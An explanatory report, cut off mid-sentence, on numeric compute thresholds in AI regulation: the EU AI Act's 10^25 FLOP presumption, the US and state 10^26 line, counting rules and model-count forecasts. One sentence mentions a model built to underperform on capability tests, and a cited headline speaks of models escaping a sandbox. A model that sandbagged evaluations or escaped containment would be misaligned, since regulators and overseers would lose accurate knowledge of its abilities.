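# Does the exact value of numeric triggers in AI regulation matter?

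## How a number in a law decides which AI developers are regulated

Many laws on artificial intelligence place much lighter requirements, or none, on developers below a numeric threshold, while developers above it have to file reports, test their models or tighten their security. In the best-known laws, the threshold is the amount of computation used to make a model. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25 arithmetic operations, while California and New York set it ten times higher, at 10^26, according to Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*. Neither the EU nor the American regulators explained why they picked these values, as the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out in *Beyond FLOPs*. The tenfold gap would matter if some developer had to comply with the EU's law but not California's, or built a different model because of where a threshold was set.

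### Counting the operations

The AI models these laws cover are very large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text split into word fragments, called tokens, and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step such as an addition or multiplication.

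A FLOP count is a total, not a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations and about a year to reach 10^26. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

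A developer can also estimate the total before training starts, from the size of the model and the amount of text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is roughly the number of operations each parameter needs for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, N counts only the active ones.

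Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.3 × 10^12) = 9.96 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 1.002 × 10^26, just over the American one. A model at the American threshold could therefore have roughly five times as many parameters and twice as much training data as a model at the European one.

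The smaller model would cross the European line with another 100 billion tokens, about 1% more text. That increase is unlikely to make a model dangerous, but this is a weak argument against having a cutoff, because any cutoff treats nearly identical cases differently, as a legal age of eighteen does for people born a day apart.

What belongs in the count is open to some dispute. The preamble to the EU's Act includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. In their figures, fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, and they thought it impractical to re-measure a model every time somebody adapted it. A difference of that size hardly matters next to a factor of ten, but the choice would matter for a developer that uses a lot of computation in the later stages.

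### Why lawmakers use a proxy

Legislators use the number of calculations needed to train a model as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for dangerous capability, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Nobody can measure that capability directly, least of all before the model exists. Environmental regulators also use proxies. Heim and Koessler note that the US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a thorough study only where it does.

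Compute is one of several proxies that lawmakers use. A revenue cutoff identifies firms that can afford to comply. California, for example, places extra duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A user cutoff identifies services with wide reach, and the EU's Digital Services Act places special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Chip-performance cutoffs apply to hardware, as in the US export rules that restrict sales of AI chips above set technical limits.

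Developers can estimate how much compute a large training run will use before it starts, because these runs cost millions of dollars and companies plan them carefully. A regulator can then ask for precautions, such as protection against theft of the model, while training is still under way. Capability tests come too late for that because they need a model to test. They are also easier to game, since a developer can choose flattering tests or build a model that does badly on them and well at the real task. Compute is harder to fake. With the same methods, less compute makes a weaker model, so a developer that stays below the threshold to avoid regulation gives up some of the capability the threshold was meant to catch. Companies that rent out chips can also check how much compute was used without seeing the model's design or data.

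Training compute is also empirically linked to what a model can do. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises, in regular patterns known as scaling laws. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each of these three relationships is loose, so the overall relationship between compute and risk is looser still. Heim and Koessler themselves call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

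Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn object to compute cutoffs because of that looseness. A developer can produce a strong model with fewer operations by using better data, a better training method, or distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another one. They cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. By the formula above, that reduction alone covers most of the gap between the American and European thresholds for a model of equal size. They conclude that a compute cutoff will always regulate some models that pose little risk and miss some that pose a serious one.

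The second problem gets worse the longer a threshold stays fixed, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a developer gets from a given amount of compute, keeps rising. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. At that pace, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach would take 10^25 after a little over three doublings, or about two and a half years. That tenfold drop is as large as the gap between the American and European thresholds.

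In ordinary usage, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Several US laws define it as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below that figure, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model can evidently be a frontier model in the ordinary sense without meeting the legal definition.

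Heim and Koessler reply to such objections that critics expect too much of the number. They argue that a compute cutoff should serve as a first filter, setting aside the many models that almost certainly pose no large-scale danger and selecting the rest for closer scrutiny. The results of that scrutiny, rather than the operation count, should determine which safeguards a developer needs.

This is a good answer to over-inclusion. A harmless model above the cutoff goes through some tests, and its developer can then drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. The EU's law even makes its cutoff a rebuttable presumption, so a model above it counts as covered unless the developer shows that it should not be.

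The reply is much weaker against under-inclusion. A model below the cutoff is never examined in the second stage, however good that stage is. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous and leave them partly to other laws. The other remedy is designation, which lets a regulator decide to bring a particular firm, service or model under the rule, in some laws even below the cutoff. The European Commission has that power over models. The California and New York laws have no explicit equivalent, as Sexton observes, so the exact number matters more there, because crossing it is the only way to come under the law.

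### When a different number would change something

Suppose a country requires a $2 million safety audit for every model trained with 10 or more units of compute, where one unit is 10^24 operations. Five developers each plan one model, and each unit of compute earns its developer $1 million in profit.

| Model | Planned compute | What it can do | What happens with the cutoff at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
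| A | 4 | Gives expert help with pathogens | No audit |
| B | 10.5 | Ordinary chatbot | Developer trims it to just under 10 |
| C | 11 | Ordinary chatbot | Developer trims it to just under 10 |
| D | 14 | Skilled at hacking | Developer pays for the audit |
| E | 40 | Forecasts the weather | Developer pays for the audit |

The developer of B loses about half a million dollars in profit by stopping short of the line, and the developer of C loses about a million. An audit costs $2 million, so both stop short. The developer of D would lose $4 million by doing the same, so it pays for the audit. Economists call the $2 million bill a notch, meaning a jump in cost or duties at the cutoff rather than a gradual rise. If the fee had started from nothing at 10 units and climbed slowly, the developers of B and C would have built them at full size. Instead, both models end up just below 10, and there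 are none between 10 and 14. This clustering is called bunching, and in a larger population it is a sign that firms adjusted to stay under the line. Model A is a case of under-inclusion and model E of over-inclusion.

Any cutoff between 20 and 30 units has the same effect, because no planned model lies in that range and the developer of E would never shrink it so far. Raising the cutoff from 10 to 20, however, lets B and C grow back to their planned size and lets D, the hacking model, go without an audit. Lowering it from 10 to 5 brings in every model except A, the one that most needed an audit. If the audit cost $100,000 instead of $2 million, no developer would shrink a model to avoid it. The effect of moving a real cutoff therefore depends on how many models lie between the values under discussion, whether firms change what they build to stay below the cutoff, and how heavy the duties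 are above it.

In July 2024, when Heim and Koessler compared the two values, a handful of models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, including GPT-4 by outside estimates, and no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore have covered some existing models, while 10^26 would have covered only future ones. By June 2025, at least 30 models had passed 10^25 and only a few had passed 10^26, according to figures from the research organisation Epoch AI cited by Sexton.

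Forecasts show more models above both thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its slower scenario and 80 in its faster one. According to Sexton, Epoch's projections for 2030 are 239 models above 10^26 and 357 above 10^25. That would leave 118 models between the two thresholds, more than today, but the lower threshold would cover only about one and a half times as many models as the higher one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a separate forecast, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

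These counts are less reliable near a cutoff, where a modest error in estimated training compute can put a model on the wrong side. For several models, the developers disclosed so little that Epoch AI could not estimate training compute directly, and McCandlish says that outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's. The counts also cover models rather than developers. If every company with a model between the two cutoffs has another above both, using the lower cutoff brings more models under the law but no new developers.

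Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers may train a model only up to the threshold, leaving it more error-prone than it would be with more training. Heim and Koessler think this avoidance is mostly self-defeating because it makes the model less capable. The invented example allows for both, since developers shrink models that are a little above the threshold but not those far above it. Which view fits real developers depends on how many of them are near the threshold and how burdensome crossing it would be. Models clustered just below it would be evidence of avoidance, but AI companies mostly keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have little data to check. Where two jurisdictions use different numbers, a firm may instead try regulatory arbitrage, arranging its business or product so that the lighter rule applies without changing what it does.

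A cutoff that is too low does little harm if developers above it only have to submit a form. In Europe, however, a developer above 10^25 must notify the Commission, evaluate its model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Heim and Koessler suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a crude measure should trigger only light and provisional duties, and that stricter duties call for a higher cutoff. On that view, whether 10^25 is too low depends on which duties it triggers.

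David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed US threshold of 10^25 FLOP, arguing that it could raise costs for smaller developers and favour richer laboratories, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). How far he is right depends on how much it costs to comply with the duties attached to the threshold, but small firms can certainly reach it. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at about $7 million in 2024, against $70 million for 10^26. Those figures rest on an optimistic assumption about chip rental prices and exclude staff and earlier experiments. The amount of compute a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold comes within reach of smaller firms over time.

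## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

Under the EU's AI Act, training a model with more than 10^25 operations is evidence that it belongs to the regulated class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", though the developer may dispute that evidence. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, that comes specifically from the most capable of these models.

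### How Article 51 works

The Act's central term is "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model enters the regulated class if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged by technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The number appears only in the article's second paragraph, under which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

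Because the definition compares a model with its rivals, the standard rises whenever a developer releases a better model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the Commission does not read the definition as a fixed level of capability. The threshold of 10^25 operations, however, stays the same until the Commission amends it. It fitted the definition well enough in 2023, when the largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra, used an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, so any model above the threshold was within a factor of five of the largest. Developers passed 10^26 in early 2025, yet the law still presumes that a new model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations is among the most advanced.

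A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the cutoff, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects it to estimate the total number of operations before the main training run begins. In the notification, the developer may object that its model, exceptionally, falls short of the leading ones. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet, and the Commission advises it to describe the model's design, data and training methods as well.

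The Commission considers how far a model exceeds 10^25 operations, so a developer at 1.2 × 10^25 should have an easier case than one at 9 × 10^25. Safeguards don't help a developer's case, because the Commission holds that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks and that the safeguards are part of complying with the law.

The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the developer wins, the duties end on the day it hears the decision. It must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can later bring the model back under the rules. This procedure helps a small firm just over the line much less than a higher cutoff would, because the firm has to carry out the risk assessment while arguing that it should not have to.

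The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*). According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this power exists because a model behind the state of the art may still pose systemic risks through its reach or through scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

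In the European Union, the number mostly determines who has the burden of proof. Above 10^25, the developer must show that its model does not belong with the most advanced, while below it the Commission must show that the model is equivalent to them. A cutoff of 10^26 would shift that burden to the Commission for every model in between, though the Commission could still apply the same rules to any model it showed to be equivalent. The shift would matter in practice because developers only have to notify the Commission about models above the cutoff, so it would have to find the others itself.

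Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" change the number when this is needed for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the Act. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. Better algorithms would be a reason to lower the cutoff, while cheaper computation would be a reason to raise it.

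### What crossing the line adds

Every provider of a general-purpose model, whether the model is above or below 10^25 operations, must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers must also give information to companies that build products on the model, and providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

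A provider whose model crosses 10^25 operations must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the machines that hold it. Serious incidents include major security breaches, such as theft of the model's parameters. These duties last for the model's whole life. The Commission treats that life as starting with the main training run and including everything the same provider later does to the model, so an update does not reset the count.

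The jump is larger for developers that release their models under a free and open-source licence. Below the line, they are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative. When they cross it, they lose both exemptions and take on the systemic-risk duties at the same time. Crossing the line brings extra work and closer supervision, but the maximum fine stays the same.

### Where 10^25 came from and what it cost

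The negotiators settled the Act's main terms in December 2023 but never explained why they chose 10^25. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that they probably meant to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. Epoch AI's database of notable models fits that explanation, with four models above 10^25 by the end of 2023 and none a year earlier. A cutoff of 10^24 would have covered 19 models, and a cutoff of 10^26 would have covered none.

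On this account, the threshold reflected the state of the industry in one winter. Nobody had found that models became dangerous at 10^25 operations. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary from August 2026, finds no strong technical basis for either the European or the American threshold.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, published in March 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated the cost of training runs of both sizes. He assumed they would use Nvidia's H100, then the company's latest chip, at 40% of its peak of about 2,000 trillion operations a second. Each chip would then perform 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^25 operations would take about 3.5 million chip-hours and cost $6.9 million at $2 an hour. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which raised the estimate to $10.4 million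 for 10^25 operations and $104 million for 10^26. With the older A100 chip, he estimated the larger run at $119 million before that allowance.

The peak speed in this estimate depends on 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that lets the chip do more operations per second. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that switches to lower-precision arithmetic reaches the cutoff for less money.

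Clark predicted from the prices that the EU would regulate far more firms and systems than it had expected when it drafted the law. Clark reasoned that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many companies had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French developer Mistral on its Mistral Large model. Clark was right at least about the number of models, since Epoch AI had counted about 30 above the European cutoff by April 2025.

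### What goes into the total

How exact a cutoff is depends on the rules for measuring against it. The Act's preamble says little beyond that compute used for activities meant to improve a model before release should count. The European Commission added the details in guidelines in July 2025. These do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission's guidelines also contain a lower threshold, because the Act has no practical test for whether a model is general-purpose. Under the guidelines' indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify even at 10^24 operations, but an unusually versatile model below 10^23 may.

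The Commission based this figure on the computation typically used to train models with about a billion parameters. Its eight examples ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. One model with 3.8 billion parameters was below the line, while one with 600 million, trained on eleven times as much text, was above it. Officials had proposed a lower figure in their consultation that spring and raised it after deciding that several small research models in the sample were unrepresentative.

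A firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Few modifications are that large today. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal cutoff, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model. The limit can therefore depend, oddly, on what the modifier knows. If the original took 3 × 10^26 operations, a modifier that knows this can use up to 10^26 before it becomes a provider, but one that cannot find out or estimate the figure can use only a thirtieth as much.

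The rule also seems to leave a gap just under the main line. If one firm trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the line. But the second firm has added less than a third of the original compute, so under the rule it is not the provider of the version that crossed the line. The Commission could still intervene, since the rule is only a guide to whether the model has changed significantly.

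For the 10^25 cutoff, developers must count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the training of any earlier models whose parameters the developer merged into the new one. It also includes the generation of synthetic training data, even discarded samples. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those 10.

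Developers may leave out compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, and calculations repeated only to save memory. They may also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data and to train a larger "parent" model that they distil into a smaller one.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on such choices. A developer trains a model with 150 billion active parameters on 9 trillion tokens, which takes 8.1 × 10^24 operations. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic, which the developer selected as the best tenth of 10 trillion generated by an existing model of the same size. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so generating all 10 trillion took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

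| What the developer counts | Total operations | Position |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run only | 8.1 × 10^24 | Below the line |
| The run and the synthetic tokens it kept | 8.4 × 10^24 | Below the line |
| The run and all the synthetic tokens, as the Commission requires | 1.11 × 10^25 | Above the line |
| The same, if all the synthetic tokens are publicly accessible | 8.1 × 10^24 | Below the line |

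The model is the same in every row. The developer would avoid the presumption by publishing its synthetic data, even though this would not change what the model can do.

Later training can have the same effect. Fine-tuning used to add about 1% to the total, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, to improve its reasoning. With the same share of later training, a model whose main run took 8.5 × 10^24 operations would reach a total of about 1.06 × 10^25.

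Estimates of training compute are also imprecise. A developer can use the formula based on parameters and tokens, or multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. The Commission accepts either estimate if the developer believes it is accurate within 30%. A developer could therefore report, in good faith, 9.5 × 10^24 operations for a model that really took 1.2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both calculations, to reveal any large mismatch, and that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute.

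Others would include different things in the count. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, would leave out repeated calculations, as the Commission does, and also discarded versions or branches of a model, according to its *Issue Brief*. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) instead proposes counting everything that goes into a project, apart from open resources that already existed and work done only to reduce risks to society.

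In the examples above, these disagreements change a model's total by tens of per cent. That is enough to decide the status of a model near the line, but far too little to make up the tenfold difference between the European and American cutoffs. Distillation is the exception, because training the parent model can take many times more computation than the small model's own total, and the Commission leaves all of the parent's training out of the count.

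### How many models lie between 10^25 and 10^26

Only two of the roughly 30 models above 10^25 operations in April 2025 had also passed 10^26. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models will exceed each threshold up to 2028.

Their method treats compute as a budget that developers divide among models. They first projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, using weights they acknowledge are subjective. They then assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

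Kumar and Manning then divided each year's training budget among models of different sizes. The largest model took between 5% and 50% of it. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest had used about 90% of all training compute, and models in the next tenfold band had used about 9%. Kumar and Manning assumed that roughly this pattern would continue. A program drew models at random within each band until the band's budget ran out, and repeated the process 1,000 times. The table shows the median results, with the difference between them in the last column.

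| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 38 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 53 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 70 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 84 |

As in Epoch AI's projections, the difference between the numbers of models covered by the two cutoffs grows, but the ratio falls. The European cutoff covers more than six times as many models as the American one at the end of 2025, and only about twice as many by the end of 2028. The forecast ranges are wide, however, with a 90% range of 45 to 148 models above 10^26 for 2028.

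Kumar and Manning checked the method by running it on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their 90% range. But they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years, so this check provides weaker support than a test on new data would.

The forecast also covers a slightly different set of models and firms from the law. It includes some models that will never be on the European market and others, such as image generators, that may not qualify as general-purpose. But it leaves out models that aren't notable enough for the database, and it ignores firms that become providers by modifying an existing model. If Anthropic is right that outsiders overestimate its training compute, some models in the starting data may also be wrongly counted as above a threshold.

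Epoch AI reached similar figures a month later using a different method. It projected the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models per year, then assumed that the other models' sizes would be distributed below the largest as they had been in the past. Its median forecast was 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 7 and 24. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both forecasts extrapolate from the same database. Longer-range forecasts are much less certain. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528 models above 10^26.

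Epoch AI counts a model and its later refinements as one, so DeepSeek's R1 and V3, the model it is built on, are a single entry. The Commission does the same when one company makes both the model and its refinements, so these counts are a reasonable guide to how many filings it would receive.

### Enforcement and the pressure to raise the number

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, including any of the roughly 30 models in the April 2025 count that were on sale there. Until then, the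 Commission can apply the full rules only to newer models.

The Council and the Parliament amended the Act in May 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards for them were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The lawmakers did not change the compute cutoff. The AI Act Service Desk's text of Article 51, which includes the amendments up to 27 July 2026, still sets the cutoff at 10^25 operations.

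Several parties have asked for a higher threshold. Erben and colleagues (2025) recommended 10^26, arguing that 10^25 catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for an increase to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission planned to brief member states on its intentions that September.

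An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April the Commission had still not committed to a new number, although tens of models were likely to cross the existing threshold within months.

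The French and German position suggests that the exact value matters most in Europe for developers whose largest model falls between the current cutoff and the higher one. Raising the cutoff would exclude these developers but still cover a company with a model at 3 × 10^26 operations. The two governments evidently expect some of their own firms to be among those excluded.

The case for 10^26 as a lasting threshold is weaker. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will have passed 10^26 by the end of 2026. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would bring the count close to that target for about a year. The Commission would then have to raise it again or tie it to the largest models of the day.

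A cutoff of 10^26 would also miss some models the Act is meant to cover, such as the frontier Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer operations. The Commission would have to designate those one by one.

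## The American line at 10^26 operations and the frontier models below it

Raising the European cutoff to 10^26 would match the American one, which has no firmer basis. The American number began as a stopgap in President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers should report to the federal government, and to keep the definition up to date. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The order contained no explanation for that value. No model released by then had reached it, and outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of that amount.

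Developers above the line only had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters and the results of their safety tests. The order also set a line a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, evidently because its drafters considered those data more dangerous. Another cutoff applied to data centres able to perform 10^20 operations a second. A data centre of that size would need 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, and about 29 days at 40% of full speed. The two cutoffs are therefore consistent, since a reportable data centre could train a reportable model in about a month, but this doesn't explain why reporting should start at 10^26 rather than, say, 3 × 10^25.

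In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule. It would have raised the network speed at which a data centre became reportable from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, and kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule had not taken effect when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

A week before that, the department had used the same number in its AI Diffusion rule, which required a licence to export the parameters of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. But the rule exempted models whose developers had published the parameters, and also any unpublished model less capable than the best published one. As open models improved, the effective threshold would have risen without an amendment. The department rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

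### How the states took over the number

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, attached much heavier duties to the same figure. Developers would have had to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, maintain the ability to shut them down, and hire an outside auditor every year. If stricter duties call for a higher cutoff, as Heim and Koessler suggest, a number meant for federal reporting was an odd choice for a law requiring annual audits. The bill kept the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which suggests its drafters copied the definition.

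The first version of Wiener's bill added its own clause covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That clause would have kept the capability standard fixed while the compute needed to reach it fell, and it would probably have covered many of the models now under the line. Wiener dropped it in June 2024, after developers complained that they could not tell in advance which models it covered.

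A cost test replaced it. To be covered, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train at market prices. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost $70 million in 2024. At that price, a training run reached $100 million only at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test was the stricter of the two. With the price of compute halving every two years, that point would have risen to about 2.9 × 10^26 by 2026. The bill's effective threshold was therefore rising while better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a new state body with power to update the definition from 2027, which shows that lawmakers expected it to need revision.

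Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting to the approach behind the number. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he wrote that a law aimed only at the most expensive and largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". He added that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

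Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compared kinds of thresholds, such as those based on developer size, training cost, risk evaluation results and effect on the public. It judged compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures, but thought it best combined with other measures for most purposes. It left open where the compute threshold should be set.

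A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept the same compute figure. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no minimum training cost, so it is broader in that respect, though its heaviest duties also depend on the developer's revenue.

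The law uses the threshold to decide both which companies it covers and which of their models count. A company's largest model determines whether it is a frontier developer. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, but not for a model below the threshold, however capable. Developers calculate their own training compute, and the state may never see the calculation because California has no equivalent of the notice that developers must give the European Commission.

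California's legislators warn in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require another law. The Department of Technology must advise them every year on whether to update the definitions, starting by 1 January 2027. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes this annual review as a way to keep the law up to date with technology. The department can only recommend a new number, whereas the European Commission can adopt one itself.

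New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and a $100 million cost test like the one in SB 1047. Unlike California, New York also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, and a draft of a Great American AI Act in Congress also used the number.

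AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of the three state laws, says all three are built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which also examines international rules, finds that the frameworks mostly agree on what developers should do but disagree more about whom and what to cover.

When states copy the same threshold, a company that operates in three of them can do one calculation to learn whether it is covered in each, which may well be worth more than a slightly better number in one state. But the agreement among American laws is not evidence that 10^26 is the right number, because they all repeat a single choice made in 2023, for a different purpose, when the line was above every existing model. IT之家 reports that even Anthropic, which supported SB 53, called 10^26 a starting point.

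### Frontier models below the line

By late 2026 some of the most capable models fell below the 10^26 line. On 4 December Sam McCandlish disclosed in a post that most of the year's Claude models had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and some far fewer. McCandlish did not say which models these were, or how many. "Most" suggests that at least one was above the line, in which case Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's law, but its models below the line would not legally need transparency reports. Anthropic publishes safety documents with its models anyway, so the immediate effect may be slight, but a less forthcoming company in the same position could publish nothing about such models.

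It is also unclear how closely Anthropic's count matches the legal one. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the figure as the compute used in a single training run. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, McCandlish clarified that it includes the reinforcement learning after the main run. California counts all the compute the developer has used on a model, including on earlier versions. If Anthropic took a model that had used 7 × 10^25 operations and trained it further with another 5 × 10^25, neither run would pass 10^26, but the legal total would be 1.2 × 10^26. How synthetic data and larger parent models are counted could make a similar difference.

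Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the same thread, tried to work out which models McCandlish meant. Nesov thinks the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, and Opus 5.5 probably took more than 10^26 operations to train. The models most likely to fall below that line are Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0. These are guesses, and Nesov's revisions to them show how little outsiders can tell about the computing power used to train a model.

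Nesov had previously put the early training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations. That corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each one, or 78 trillion tokens:

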